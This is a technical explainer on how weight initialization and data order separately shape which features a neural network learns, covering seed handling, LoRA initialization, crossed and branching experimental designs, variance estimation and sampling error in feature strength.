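# Data order and weight initialization as separate sources of variation in what a neural network learns

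## What a training seed controls and when two features are nearly tied

Data order and weight initialization are two sources of randomness in training a neural network. Training adjusts the network's many internal values, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. A program usually draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the examples to set their order, so two runs with the same code and data but different random numbers end with different weights. The two models often score about the same on a held-out test, yet they may rely on different properties of the input and then give different answers on inputs that differ in kind from the test examples.

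The gap between runs can be large enough to matter. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a new dataset. They made five copies for each pairing of model and dataset, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one copy of a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another had 0.82. Something random caused that difference, but the scores alone can't identify what, because a seed can control several sources of randomness.

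### Minibatches, epochs and seeds

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent or a close relative of it. The program measures the model's errors with a single number, the loss, and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

w_new = w_old − η·g

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing g on the whole training set would be slow, so each step uses a different small group of examples, called a minibatch. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used library for language models, lists defaults of 8 examples per minibatch and three epochs. On a single device, a training set of 2,000 examples then yields 250 updates per epoch and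 750 in all.

Programs either shuffle the examples once before training or shuffle them again before each epoch. The order matters because each update changes the weights at which the program computes the next gradient. The same 2,000 examples in a different order therefore take the weights along a different path, whereas the 250 gradients of an epoch would add up to the same total in any order if the weights stayed fixed. In a linear model, the different paths still lead to equally low loss. Summers and Dinneen (2021) point out in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that such a model reaches the lowest possible loss from any starting weights, given the usual loss function and a suitable learning rate. Deeper networks have no such guarantee, and many different settings of their weights can fit the same data.

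A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting integer, the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same numbers. The initialization seed fixes the starting values of all weights that a model does not inherit from an earlier one. The data-order seed fixes the sequence in which a given set of examples appears. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020) describes a data order as one permutation drawn from all permutations of the training set, and an initialization as one set of draws from a normal distribution.

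A single seed usually sets both the starting weights and the data order. The Hugging Face library has a "seed" setting, which defaults to 42, and an optional "data_seed" for shuffling; if "data_seed" is left empty, shuffling uses "seed". Dodge and colleagues found that earlier research on fine-tuning had also generally used one seed for both. A researcher who reports results "over five seeds" has therefore usually changed the starting weights and the data order together, so no one can tell from the five results how much each contributed.

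In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Fixing the random seed in the Trainer does not produce the same results across runs*, a user trained the same classifier twice with the seed set to 123 and got slightly different scores. The user suspected the shuffling, but another participant traced the difference to the starting weights. The user had created the model, with its new random output layer, before the seed took effect, so the two runs had the same data order but different initial weights.

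An experiment on data order or initialization also has to hold other sources of randomness fixed. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and data augmentation alters the examples at random, for instance by flipping images. Hardware also adds variation, because floating-point addition gives slightly different results when the order of the terms changes, and graphics processors add many terms in parallel in whatever order they arrive. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. No seed controls this variation; a user can only switch it off and accept slower training. PyTorch has a command that seeds the generators on all devices at once, but PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across platforms or releases. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural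 Network Training*, add that a new data order also changes the order of the additions, so changing only the data-order seed still introduces a little rounding noise.

### The order of the data and the choice of the data

The training sample is the particular finite set of examples collected from a much larger population. Chance affects which examples it contains, so a second collection of 2,000 examples would differ from the first. Reshuffling the sample changes only the order of the examples, so any accidental pattern in the set remains.

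In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied data sampling, weight initialization and data order separately, with 200 seeds for each. They simulated new data samples by bootstrapping, or drawing examples from the existing data with replacement. Across tasks ranging from image classification to small-protein binding, resampling the data changed measured performance most. Initialization generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as data order. However, they measured overall performance, which may not change when a model relies on a different feature.

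In two situations, data order can't be cleanly separated from the choice of training examples. If the seed also picks the training set, as when a script randomly splits one dataset into training and test sets, changing the seed changes the examples too. And if a run stops before the end of its first epoch, the order determines which examples the model trains on.

### What "initialization" covers in each kind of training

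The phrase "a different initialization" can refer to billions of random numbers or to none.

When a network trains from scratch, every weight starts at a random value, typically drawn from a distribution centred on zero whose width depends on the number of connections into the layer. Pretraining, the long first training of a language model, starts this way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used separate seeds for the starting weights and the shuffled data order, which were the only sources of randomness in its runs.

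In fine-tuning, few of the weights start at random. BERT, for example, is a pretrained language model that represents a text as numbers. To use it as a classifier, a researcher attaches a new output layer, and only that layer starts at random. In the experiments of Dodge and colleagues, it held 2,048 of some 340 million weights. All the others came from pretraining and started out identical in every run.

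Adapter training is an intermediate case. The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021) as a substitute for retraining the whole model that takes fewer resources. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two narrow trainable matrices, so that the model computes with W₀ + s·B·A, where s is a fixed scale. A starts with random values and B with zeros. The product is then zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one, whatever the seed.

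The seed still takes effect at the first update. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, then by the chain rule the gradient for B is s·G·Aᵀ and the gradient for A is s·Bᵀ·G, where ᵀ marks a transpose. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and the adapter would never learn. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) gives this as the reason for starting one of them at nonzero values. If only B starts at zero, the first update leaves A unchanged and moves B in a direction that depends on the random numbers in A. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives these initial gradients for the usual way of drawing A. Two adapters with different seeds therefore start as the same function but differ from the first update on, even if they receive the same minibatches in the same order.

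Full fine-tuning of a generative model, one that predicts the next piece of a text, usually adds no new weights because the output layer already exists. The run starts from the pretrained values, so once dropout is off, a seed mainly changes the data order. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) works in this setting. Its fine-tuning runs load the pretrained weights and reset the rest of the training setup, so the fine-tuning seeds control the data order, while the pretraining seeds set both the starting weights and the order. The pretrained model itself began from random weights, but every copy fine-tuned from it inherits the result of the same draw.

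*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a seed as affecting a fine-tuned model through the order of the batches and the initialization of the parameters. The seed affects initialization only when fine-tuning adds weights, so general statements like this one need that qualification.

### Two cues for one label

Suppose that a network has to sort images of a single coloured shape into class 1 and class 2. Images in class 1 are mostly red and mostly circles; images in class 2 are mostly blue and mostly squares. Colour and shape are both features here, that is, properties of the input that a model can use to predict the label. (The literature on images often speaks of "cues".) The predictive strength of a feature is how often it agrees with the label. It has one value in the population and, in general, a slightly different one in any given sample. Let the population contain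 these proportions, per 1,000 images:

| | Shape agrees with the label | Shape disagrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour agrees with the label | 850 | 50 |
| Colour disagrees with the label | 40 | 60 |

Colour agrees with the label on 900 images and shape on 890, so colour is the stronger feature by one percentage point. The two features point to the same class on 910 images, including the 60 on which both are wrong. Only the other 90 images provide evidence that could separate the two features.

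This is a near tie if the two features are also about equally easy to learn. Without those 90 images, colour and shape would indicate the same class on every training image, and a network could fit the sample equally well with either. That would be an exact tie, because no training example would favour one feature over the other. Equal strength alone would not produce an exact tie. If colour and shape each agreed with the label on 895 images but failed on different ones, they would still conflict on some images, and a model could learn from those.

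The seed can decide between two equally predictive features only when neither is clearly easier to learn. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) showed this with exact ties in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* They trained three types of network on small synthetic images in which colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so that each cue alone predicted the label perfectly. All three types relied mostly on colour, and the ranking of the cues hardly changed across ten runs with different random initializations. On photographs of faces the preference was weaker, but the networks still favoured ethnicity first, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues explain this by simplicity. Cues with a short description correspond to a larger region of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end there. Whether or not that explanation holds in general, the ranking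 shows that equal predictive strength does not make the outcome random.

### Why test accuracy hides the choice

Developers usually check a trained model by measuring its accuracy on held-out examples from the same population as the training data. In the example, a model that follows colour alone scores 90% and a model that follows shape alone scores 89%. A developer who sees 89.6% on a test set of ordinary size can tell almost nothing about which cue the model uses. If the cues were tied so exactly in the population that both models gave the same answer to every test image, no number of ordinary test images could tell the models apart.

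Averages also hide other differences between runs. Zhuang and colleagues found that an image classifier's accuracy on single classes varied between runs up to 23 times as much as its overall accuracy did. In a case closer to the present problem, Yang and Park compared pretrained models that differed only in the pretraining seed. Some later failed on new combinations of familiar items, even though they had fitted the fine-tuning task as well as the models that succeeded.

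An out-of-distribution test avoids this problem by using a different mix of inputs from the training data, chosen so that models relying on different features give different answers. Here the test images would be red squares and blue circles. A model that follows colour puts a red square in class 1, and a model that follows shape puts it in class 2. With two classes, every answer matches exactly one of the cues, so the share of answers that match colour measures how much the model relies on it. Such images may also appear in training. In the near tie they make up 9% of the population, and the test is out-of-distribution because it contains only these images.

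With more classes or more cues, the procedure takes an extra step. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a test in which the tester labels the same images once by colour and once by shape, then computes the model's accuracy under each labelling. Scimeca and colleagues prove that, over all combinations of L classes, a model that follows one cue perfectly scores 100% for that cue and 1/L for every other.

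The method can only detect cues that somebody has labelled. On the face photographs, the three labelled cues together did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all the cues agreed, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect a fourth cue that nobody had labelled. Each run also needs its own score. If ten models average 50% for colour, all ten may mix the cues evenly, or five may follow colour and five shape, and only the second pattern shows chance deciding between nearly tied cues.

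Where that second pattern does appear, it is an open question whether the starting weights, the data order, or the particular pairing of the two decided the outcome of each run. The answer could well differ between a network whose weights all began at random and a fine-tuned model with no randomly initialized weights. The other open question is whether colour's one-point lead in the population holds in the training sample. The lead comes from a difference of 50 images against 40 in every 1,000, so an unlucky sample can reverse it. Every run on that sample, under any seed, would then learn from data in which shape is the stronger cue.

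## How experiments separate the two sources

To find out why one run follows colour and another follows shape, a researcher needs separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, and a plan for changing them. Researchers use four designs, and a simple model shows what each one measures. Let Y_ij be the outcome of the run with initialization i and data order j, for instance the share of red squares and blue circles that the finished model sorts by colour. Then

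Y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + (ab)_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the average over all possible runs. The main effect a_i is the average for initialization i over all data orders, minus μ, and b_j is the average for data order j over all initializations, minus μ. The interaction (ab)_ij is what this pairing adds beyond the two main effects. The residual e_ij is the part that would change if the same pairing were run again.

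Seeds are random draws, so the variance of the effects a_i across seeds, σ²_a, matters more than the size of any single a_i. If the four terms are independent, the total variance between runs is σ²_a + σ²_b + σ²_ab + σ²_e, and the dominant source is the one with the largest variance.

### Changing one seed and fixing the other

The design that takes the least compute changes one seed and holds everything else constant. Summers and Dinneen made this a formal protocol. They gave each source its own seed, then trained 100 models, varying one seed and fixing the rest. They eliminated variation from hardware rounding while testing the other sources. They measured each source's effect by the standard deviation of its 100 results.

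Some studies keep the data order fixed across seeds by accident. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of language models that also take images as input, reports standard deviations over three seeds. The seed set the starting weights and the dropout but was not passed to the program that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the same minibatches in the same order. Other studies fix the order for convenience. In two of the three sets of experiments in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed changed only the initialization, because unshuffled data loads faster.

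Suppose that a researcher fixes initialization 1 and varies the data order. The outcomes are

Y_1j = (μ + a_1) + b_j + (ab)_1j + e_1j

The part in brackets is the same in every run. Everything else varies with j, so the variance between these runs is, on average over the choice of the fixed initialization, σ²_b + σ²_ab + σ²_e. It contains the effect of data order, the interaction and the residual noise, and the design offers no way to pull them apart. Varying the initialization at one fixed order likewise gives σ²_a + σ²_ab + σ²_e. The two variances together count the interaction and the residual twice:

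(σ²_a + σ²_ab + σ²_e) + (σ²_b + σ²_ab + σ²_e) = total + σ²_ab + σ²_e

When errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. Standard deviations measured by varying one source at a time follow that rule only if the interaction and the residual are both zero.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the loss of the language models had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were additive and there were no residual noise, the standard deviation with both varying would be about 0.0105. Taken at face value, the gap implies that interaction and residual noise account for 63% of the total variance, initialization for 23%, and data order for 14%. These shares are very rough because each standard deviation comes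 from only five models.

### Crossing every initialization with every order

In a crossed design, researchers train a model for every pairing of I initialization seeds with J data-order seeds, preferably R times per pairing. The results form a grid with a row for each initialization and a column for each data order. Researchers compare how much the row averages, the column averages and the individual cells vary.

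Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives the estimators for a grid of the same form, in which every trained game-playing agent plays every test map several times. For initializations and data orders they start from four mean squares, where ȳ is the overall average, ȳ_i the average of row i, ȳ_j the average of column j and ȳ_ij the average of one cell:

- MS_A = J·R·Σ(ȳ_i − ȳ)² / (I − 1)
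- MS_B = I·R·Σ(ȳ_j − ȳ)² / (J − 1)
- MS_AB = R·Σ(ȳ_ij − ȳ_i − ȳ_j + ȳ)² / ((I − 1)(J − 1))
- MS_E = Σ(y_ijr − ȳ_ij)² / (I·J·(R − 1))

The variance estimates are differences between them:

- residual: σ²_e = MS_E
- interaction: σ²_ab = (MS_AB − MS_E) / R
- initialization: σ²_a = (MS_A − MS_AB) / (J·R)
- data order: σ²_b = (MS_B − MS_AB) / (I·R)

The subtractions are necessary because averaging a row over five orders still leaves a fifth of the interaction variance, which would otherwise count as an effect of the initialization. Chance can make a difference negative, and Reveron-Fonseca then reports zero. With only one run per pairing, as in Dodge and colleagues' grid of fine-tuned BERT models, MS_E cannot be computed, and MS_AB estimates the interaction and the residual together.

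*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) used both designs on networks that generate images. It scored each network by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Training these networks involves a third source of randomness, because the loss adds fresh noise at every step. Varying only the noise gave a standard deviation in FID of 0.34, varying only the initialization gave 0.29, and varying only the data order gave 0.22. If the three effects were independent and additive, varying all three together would give a standard deviation of 0.50, but the measured value was 0.44. With about 25 networks per condition, that gap is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence of an interaction.

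Dufour and colleagues' crossed grid, which paired 10 initializations with 15 draws of data order and noise, is much better evidence than their experiments that varied one source at a time. Some initializations were somewhat better on average, but the same initialization could rank in the top three with one draw and in the bottom three with another. The initialization with the best average came first with only 5 of the 15 draws. How well a draw did with one initialization hardly helped predict how well it would do with another. The spread they had measured by changing the order or the noise at one fixed initialization was therefore probably mostly interaction between the initialization and the draw. Those earlier experiments could not distinguish this interaction from an effect of the order or the noise alone.

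Yang and Park crossed the initializations of ten pretraining runs with the data orders of the same ten runs and measured out-of-distribution accuracy. A run's original accuracy did not predict how well its initialization would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initializations.

### When the pairing decides everything

An extreme case makes the consequence plain. Take two initializations, A and B, and two data orders, 1 and 2. Score a model 1 if it learns colour and 0 if it learns shape, and suppose that the four runs are the only possible ones and always come out the same way:

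| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization A | colour (1) | shape (0) | 0.5 |
| Initialization B | shape (0) | colour (1) | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both rows average 0.5, so neither initialization favours colour, and the main effect of initialization is zero. Both columns average 0.5 too, so the main effect of data order is zero. Each run still lies 0.5 above or below the overall average, so the total variance is 0.25, all of it from the interaction.

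Neither data order nor initialization dominates when knowing one seed without the other gives no information about the outcome. Yet a researcher who fixes initialization A and changes the order sees the model switch from colour to shape, and may conclude that data order decides the outcome. A colleague who fixes order 1 and changes the initialization sees the same switch and may conclude that initialization does. Each measures a variance of 0.25, which is 100% of the total, so the two shares sum to 200%.

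Such a pattern could arise if the first few minibatches of order 1 push the weights in a direction that strengthens colour from start A and shape from start B. Real cases may be less extreme, but some interaction is hard to avoid when the outcome is a choice between two features. Even if the starting weights and the order make separate, equally strong contributions that add up, a third of the variance comes from interaction once the sum is turned into a yes-or-no choice.

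### Repeating an identical pairing

The residual is easy to measure by training the same pairing several times with every seed fixed and looking at the spread in results. Dufour and colleagues did this 24 times. Rounding differences between graphics processors made the final weights of most runs differ by 5–6% of their overall size, but the standard deviation of the FID was 0.047, about a tenth of what new seeds produced. Almost none of the variation in that setting was therefore residual. However, Summers and Dinneen found that rounding alone could make trained image classifiers vary about as much as a new seed did.

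If the hardware and software repeat a run exactly, σ²_e is zero, and a crossed design needs only one run per pairing of initialization and data order to identify the interaction. Reveron-Fonseca's agents trained on a laptop processor, and running a seed again reproduced the weights bit for bit. If dropout draws its random numbers from the initialization seed, as it did in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, its effect counts as part of the initialization's effect.

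Exact repetition, however, can make training instability look like an interaction between initialization and data order. If any tiny change sends training to a different result, then with rounding noise switched off, each cell of the grid holds an arbitrary but reproducible outcome, and the estimated interaction is large. This is not evidence that certain starting weights suit certain orders. A researcher can check by running the same pairing again with rounding noise switched on, or with one weight changed by a minute amount. If the outcomes vary as widely as they do across the grid, the interaction comes from training instability.

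### Branching from a shared checkpoint

The fourth design changes the data order partway through training. A researcher trains one model for k steps and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training algorithm's internal state. Several runs then continue from that copy, each with its own order for the remaining data. If the checkpoint falls in the middle of an epoch, each run should shuffle only the examples not yet used in that epoch; otherwise the runs will also differ in how often they train on each example.

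The variance between the branches combines the effect of data order after step k, its interaction with the checkpoint, and the residual. With k = 0, this is the one-at-a-time design for data order. Repeating the experiment with later values of k shows when a model settles on a feature. If all branches from step 500 follow colour while branches from step 50 split between colour and shape, the choice was made between those steps. Summers and Dinneen varied the branching point, with 100 models for each setting, and found that the spread among the final models shrank only gradually as the branches started later.

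Branching from a single parent can't show the effect of initialization, because all the branches share it. With several parents, the differences between families reflect both the starting weights and the order of the first k steps, and the experiment can separate these effects only if the parents come from a crossed grid. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model is a branching experiment in which the copies share all of pretraining. Yang and Park used several parents, fine-tuning seven pretrained models with fourteen data orders each.

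### Drawing new data as well

All four designs keep the same training sample throughout. Bouthillier and colleagues also varied the sample by bootstrapping, and tested each model on the examples its bootstrap draw had missed. For each of their five tasks, they fixed the hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate chosen before training, and then changed one source at a time. They did 200 runs for each source and another 200 with every seed fixed. The fixed-seed runs measured the residual noise, which was necessary because they could not get the image segmentation pipeline to repeat exactly.

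In the study, resampling the data caused the most variation, well ahead of initialization and data order, which were about level. Repeating the hyperparameter search in a separate set of runs caused about as much variation as changing the initialization. The variances from the individual sources did not add up to the total.

Data sampling ranked first, but each new draw changed the test set as well as the training set. On the three classification tasks, the spread was close to √(τ(1−τ)/m), the standard deviation expected from testing a fixed model with error rate τ on m random examples. Much of the "data" variance may therefore come from which examples were drawn for the test set. A study of how training data affects the features a network learns would ideally resample only the training set and score every model on the same test examples.

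Researchers can cross initializations with samples, but each sample needs its own set of data orders. A shuffle that puts item 731 first puts a different image first in each sample, so "data order 3" is a different sequence of images in each sample.

### How many runs the estimates need

For roughly bell-shaped outcomes, a standard deviation s estimated from n independent runs has a standard error of about s/√(2(n−1)). If the network relies on colour in a share p of the runs, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n).

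| Runs | Standard error of a standard deviation | Standard error of a share near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% of its value | 29 points |
| 5 | 35% | 22 points |
| 10 | 24% | 16 points |
| 25 | 14% | 10 points |
| 100 | 7% | 5 points |

The standard error of a standard deviation measured over n runs is approximately the standard deviation divided by √(2(n − 1)). Summers and Dinneen report an accuracy standard deviation of 0.23 ± 0.02 points for initialization over 100 runs, which fits this formula. With only three to five runs, the formula understates how far the true standard deviation could be above the measured one. For five runs, the 95% confidence interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value.

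Studies with so few seeds can show that runs differ, but rarely which source causes more of the variation. With five runs per source, one standard deviation must be about three times the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 100 runs per source, a ratio of 1.2 is enough. The 0.0076 and 0.0072 in *Pre-training under infinite compute* are therefore statistically indistinguishable.

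Agreement between a few runs is also weak evidence. If all five runs follow colour, the usual standard error formula for a proportion gives zero, which is wrong. Even if 45% of all runs followed shape, a set of five would all follow colour about one time in twenty. The two-by-two pattern above is also easy to get by chance, because four coin flips produce it or its mirror image in 2 cases out of 16.

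Large grids can also look more informative than they are. A grid of 25 initializations by 25 orders takes 625 runs but contains only 25 initializations, so it estimates their main effect about as precisely as 25 independent runs would. A five-by-five grid takes 25 runs and gives only five averages, one per initialization, for estimating that effect.

Adding more runs doesn't reduce the variance from a factor that stays fixed. The average of k runs that share an initialization has a variance of σ²_a + (σ²_b + σ²_ab + σ²_e)/k, which never falls below σ²_a, the variance due to initialization. Bouthillier and colleagues saw a severe case when they varied only the initialization and kept the data split and hyperparameters fixed. In their most favourable task, up to 100 such runs estimated average performance about as well as two runs in which everything varied.

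### What to measure in each run

Most of the standard deviations above describe accuracy, loss or image quality, which are poor proxies for feature choice. In the earlier example the two cues differ by one point of accuracy, so even if half the runs follow each cue, the standard deviation is only half a point. That is not much more than the 0.23 points that Summers and Dinneen measured for ordinary image classifiers. If the cues were equally strong, the split would add nothing to the standard deviation. Accuracy can also vary for reasons unrelated to features. Some of Dodge and colleagues' BERT runs failed partway through training and ended up close to guessing the most frequent label, which inflated the spread.

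Out-of-distribution accuracy is a better measure if the cues conflict in the test inputs. Yang and Park's pretrained models had a median accuracy of 0.89 on new examples of the kind they were fine-tuned on, whereas accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. It is best to give all runs the same test images, so that hard images affect every run alike, and to analyse the score itself before sorting runs into "colour models" and "shape models", because using a cut-off can greatly increase the number of runs needed. Reveron-Fonseca found that about ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate, but a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task needed about a hundred, because 76% of the verdict's variance came from chance in the evaluation episodes.

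A second measure is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers, which needs no labelled cues. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers had almost identical accuracy, yet two that differed only in initialization disagreed on 10.7% of test images. In a crossed design, researchers can compare pairs of models that share an initialization, pairs that share an order and pairs that share neither. Sharing a seed doesn't always make models more alike. In the two-by-two example, models that share one seed disagree on every conflicting image, while models that share neither always agree.

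Two models can rely on the same cue and still disagree on blurry images, so disagreement is a limited guide to the features they use. Summers and Dinneen therefore added finer measures, including the correlation between the models' full numerical outputs and the gain in accuracy from averaging them, which is zero if the models are redundant.

Representation similarity compares what happens inside the networks. Feed the same inputs to two models and record the activity of one layer in each as a table, X or Y, with a row for each input and columns that average zero. Linear centred kernel alignment, a common measure, is then

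CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if one table is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no column of one correlates with any column of the other. The calculation is expensive, and Summers and Dinneen ran it on 25 models per source instead of 100. A high value also does not prove that two models use the same cue, since both may represent colour and shape while their output layers read off different ones.

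Models with similar outputs can still differ internally. Yang and Park took models that generalized badly and trained them to imitate the outputs of one that generalized well. After this training, they matched its outputs slightly more often on ordinary text but still failed on new combinations. They improved when the researchers copied the good model's internal representation instead.

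## Sampling error in measured predictive strength

Even if colour predicts the label better than shape overall, shape can predict it better in a particular training sample by chance. How often this happens depends on the sample size, the true difference in predictive strength and how often the two features predict different labels.

### When a sample ranks two features wrongly

Let A be the stronger feature in the population and B the weaker one. Each training example scores +1 if only A agrees with the label, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is A's measured advantage over B. Only examples on which exactly one feature is right can change the ranking, because the rest score 0.

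Let d be the disagreement rate, the share of the population on which the features conflict, and let D be A's true advantage. The score has mean D. Its square is 1 on a conflict and 0 elsewhere, so the mean square is d and the variance is s² = d − D². Over n independent examples, the measured advantage has the standard error

SE = √((d − D²)/n)

If the sample contains many conflicts, the measured advantage is roughly normally distributed around D. The probability that B comes out ahead is then Φ(−D/SE), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

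Suppose A agrees with the label 91% of the time and B 90%, and their errors are independent. A alone is right on 0.91 × 0.10 = 9.1% of examples and B alone on 0.09 × 0.90 = 8.1%, which gives d = 0.172 and D = 0.01. A is therefore right in about 53% of the conflicts. The table compares this case with colour and shape, which have the same one-point gap but conflict on only 9% of images because they are often wrong on the same images.

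| Examples | Standard error, d = 0.172 | Chance of reversal, d = 0.172 | Chance of reversal, d = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.3 points | 45% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 22% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 14% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.8% | 0.04% |

For an ordinary minibatch of 32 examples, the normal approximation gives a 45% chance of reversal, but this counts half the ties as reversals. Such a batch contains five or six conflicts on average. A and B win equally many in about 17% of batches, and B wins more in about 36%.

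Overlap between the errors can greatly affect the chance of reversal. If A were right on every example that B gets right, B could not outscore A on any sample. The size of the gap matters even more. If the errors are independent, keeping the chance of reversal below 5% takes about 4,700 examples, and halving the gap to half a point would take about four times as many.

### How much comes from the sample and how much from the order

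These probabilities describe a whole training set. A network may commit itself much earlier if a small early advantage grows as training continues. Suppose that the first m of the n examples decide which feature the network uses, and that all m count equally. A's advantage in those m examples has variance s²/m, which splits into two parts:

s²/m = s²/n + s²(1/m − 1/n)

The term s²/n comes from the choice of the training sample, and every run on that dataset shares it. The rest comes from the data order, which determines which m of the n examples appear first. The order accounts for a fraction 1 − m/n of the variance.

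With m = 640, or twenty minibatches of 32, and n = 10,000, the order supplies about 94% of the variance. The first 640 examples favour the weaker feature about 27% of the time, although the full set of 10,000 does so less than 1% of the time. With n = 1,000 the chance is still 27%, but the order now supplies only 36% of the variance. The correlation between the early advantages under two different shuffles of the same sample is m/n, so it is 0.06 for the large dataset and 0.64 for the small one. Runs on the small dataset will therefore tend to make the same choice, right or wrong. Whether sample or order matters more thus depends on how much of the dataset the network sees before it commits itself. (Initialization plays no part in this calculation.)

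Once the network has seen every example, m equals n and the order's term is zero, so reshuffling cannot undo a skew in the sample. In ten epochs over 1,000 examples, the network sees 10,000 inputs, but the chance that those inputs favour B remains 22%, rather than the 0.8% it would be with 10,000 independent examples.

A linear classifier makes this exact. Code each feature as +1 or −1 for the class it indicates, and let the classifier compute a·x_A + b·x_B. Training minimizes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score in favour of the correct class. Where the features agree, the loss depends only on a + b, and where they conflict it depends only on a − b. At the minimum,

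a − b = ln(n_A/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of conflicts that A and B win in the sample. If B wins 91 conflicts and A wins 81, the fully trained classifier follows B on every conflicting input, whatever the starting weights and the order. In a deeper network, the seeds can still affect the outcome.

Averaging the early advantage over many random orders of one dataset does not remove the sample's variance, s²/n, just as averaging over runs that share an initialization does not remove that initialization's variance. With n = 1,000, m = 640 and ten orders, the standard error estimated from the spread between runs is 0.3 points, but the true standard error relative to the population is more than four times as large. If twenty runs on one dataset all follow B, that is good evidence about the dataset but weak evidence about the population, because all twenty runs use the same sample.

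Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, describe the same problem in comparisons between learning algorithms. They distinguish the oracle ranking, which holds in the population, from the empirical ranking in a finite dataset. Averaging scores over many random splits of one dataset into training and test parts reduces the variance only as far as the covariance between the scores of two splits. On real data, twenty splits could still help as much as a test set eleven times larger. But Eve and colleagues also compared image classifiers on study sets of 30 to 800 pathology images, and in nine of fourteen comparisons, a standard significance test with twenty splits did not detect the real difference in any of fifty repetitions. As the number of splits grew, the test's power levelled off at a value set by the size of the dataset.

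Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying the data sample together with the seeds, and they found that the variance from all these sources was about as large as typical published improvements. Their bootstrap method can show how uncertain a ranking is, but correcting a wrong ranking requires new examples from the population. Bootstrap samples scatter around the advantage measured in the existing data, so if B does better in those data, it will also do better in most of the bootstrap samples.

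### Exact ties and equal strength

In an exact tie, d is zero, so the measured advantage is zero in every sample and under every order. A larger dataset therefore adds no information.

When two features are equally strong but fail on different examples, D is zero but d is not, and almost every sample puts one feature ahead. With d = 0.172 and 1,000 examples, the typical lead is 1.3 points, which is larger than the true gap in the 91%-against-90% case. Chance determines which feature leads in a given sample, but the lead is the same for every run on that sample.

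The features can also tie exactly in a sample when they do not in the population. If they conflict on one example in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has no conflicts about 37% of the time. When a sample of n examples has no conflicts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the conflict rate is about 3/n.

### Statistical skew

A measured advantage affects training only through the updates it produces. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives the standard analysis of this step. It considers an invariant feature, which always predicts the label, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the label on a share p of the training examples but may not do so later. The invariant feature is enough to classify every example, but the paper shows that two kinds of skew can still lead training to produce a classifier that relies on the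 spurious one.

Geometric skew arises because a classifier that relies on the invariant feature needs larger weights to fit more examples. Using the spurious feature for the majority and the invariant feature for the few exceptions can then require less total weight than using the invariant feature for every example. The skew depends on which distinct examples the sample contains, so repeating some of them would not change it.

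Statistical skew depends on counts, so it is closer to the calculation above. In the simplest case, each feature is a single number, ±1, and the two weights w_inv and w_sp start at zero. All examples then have the same loss, so the first update moves each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. That average is 1 for the invariant feature and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for the spurious one, where p is the fraction of examples whose spurious feature matches the label. Any imbalance in the sample therefore changes w_sp from the first update. The gradients shrink as the classifier fits the examples, so removing the spurious part takes very long.

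With the exponential loss, e^(−z), and very small steps, the two weights have an exact solution. After training time t (the number of updates times the learning rate), w_sp has nearly reached its limit of ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), while w_inv keeps growing like ln t. The ratio w_sp/w_inv therefore falls only like 1/ln t. If the spurious feature agrees with the label on ten examples for every one on which it disagrees, the ratio is about 0.18 at t = 1,000 and about 0.09 at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a wider class of linear tasks. The bound is zero when p = 0.5.

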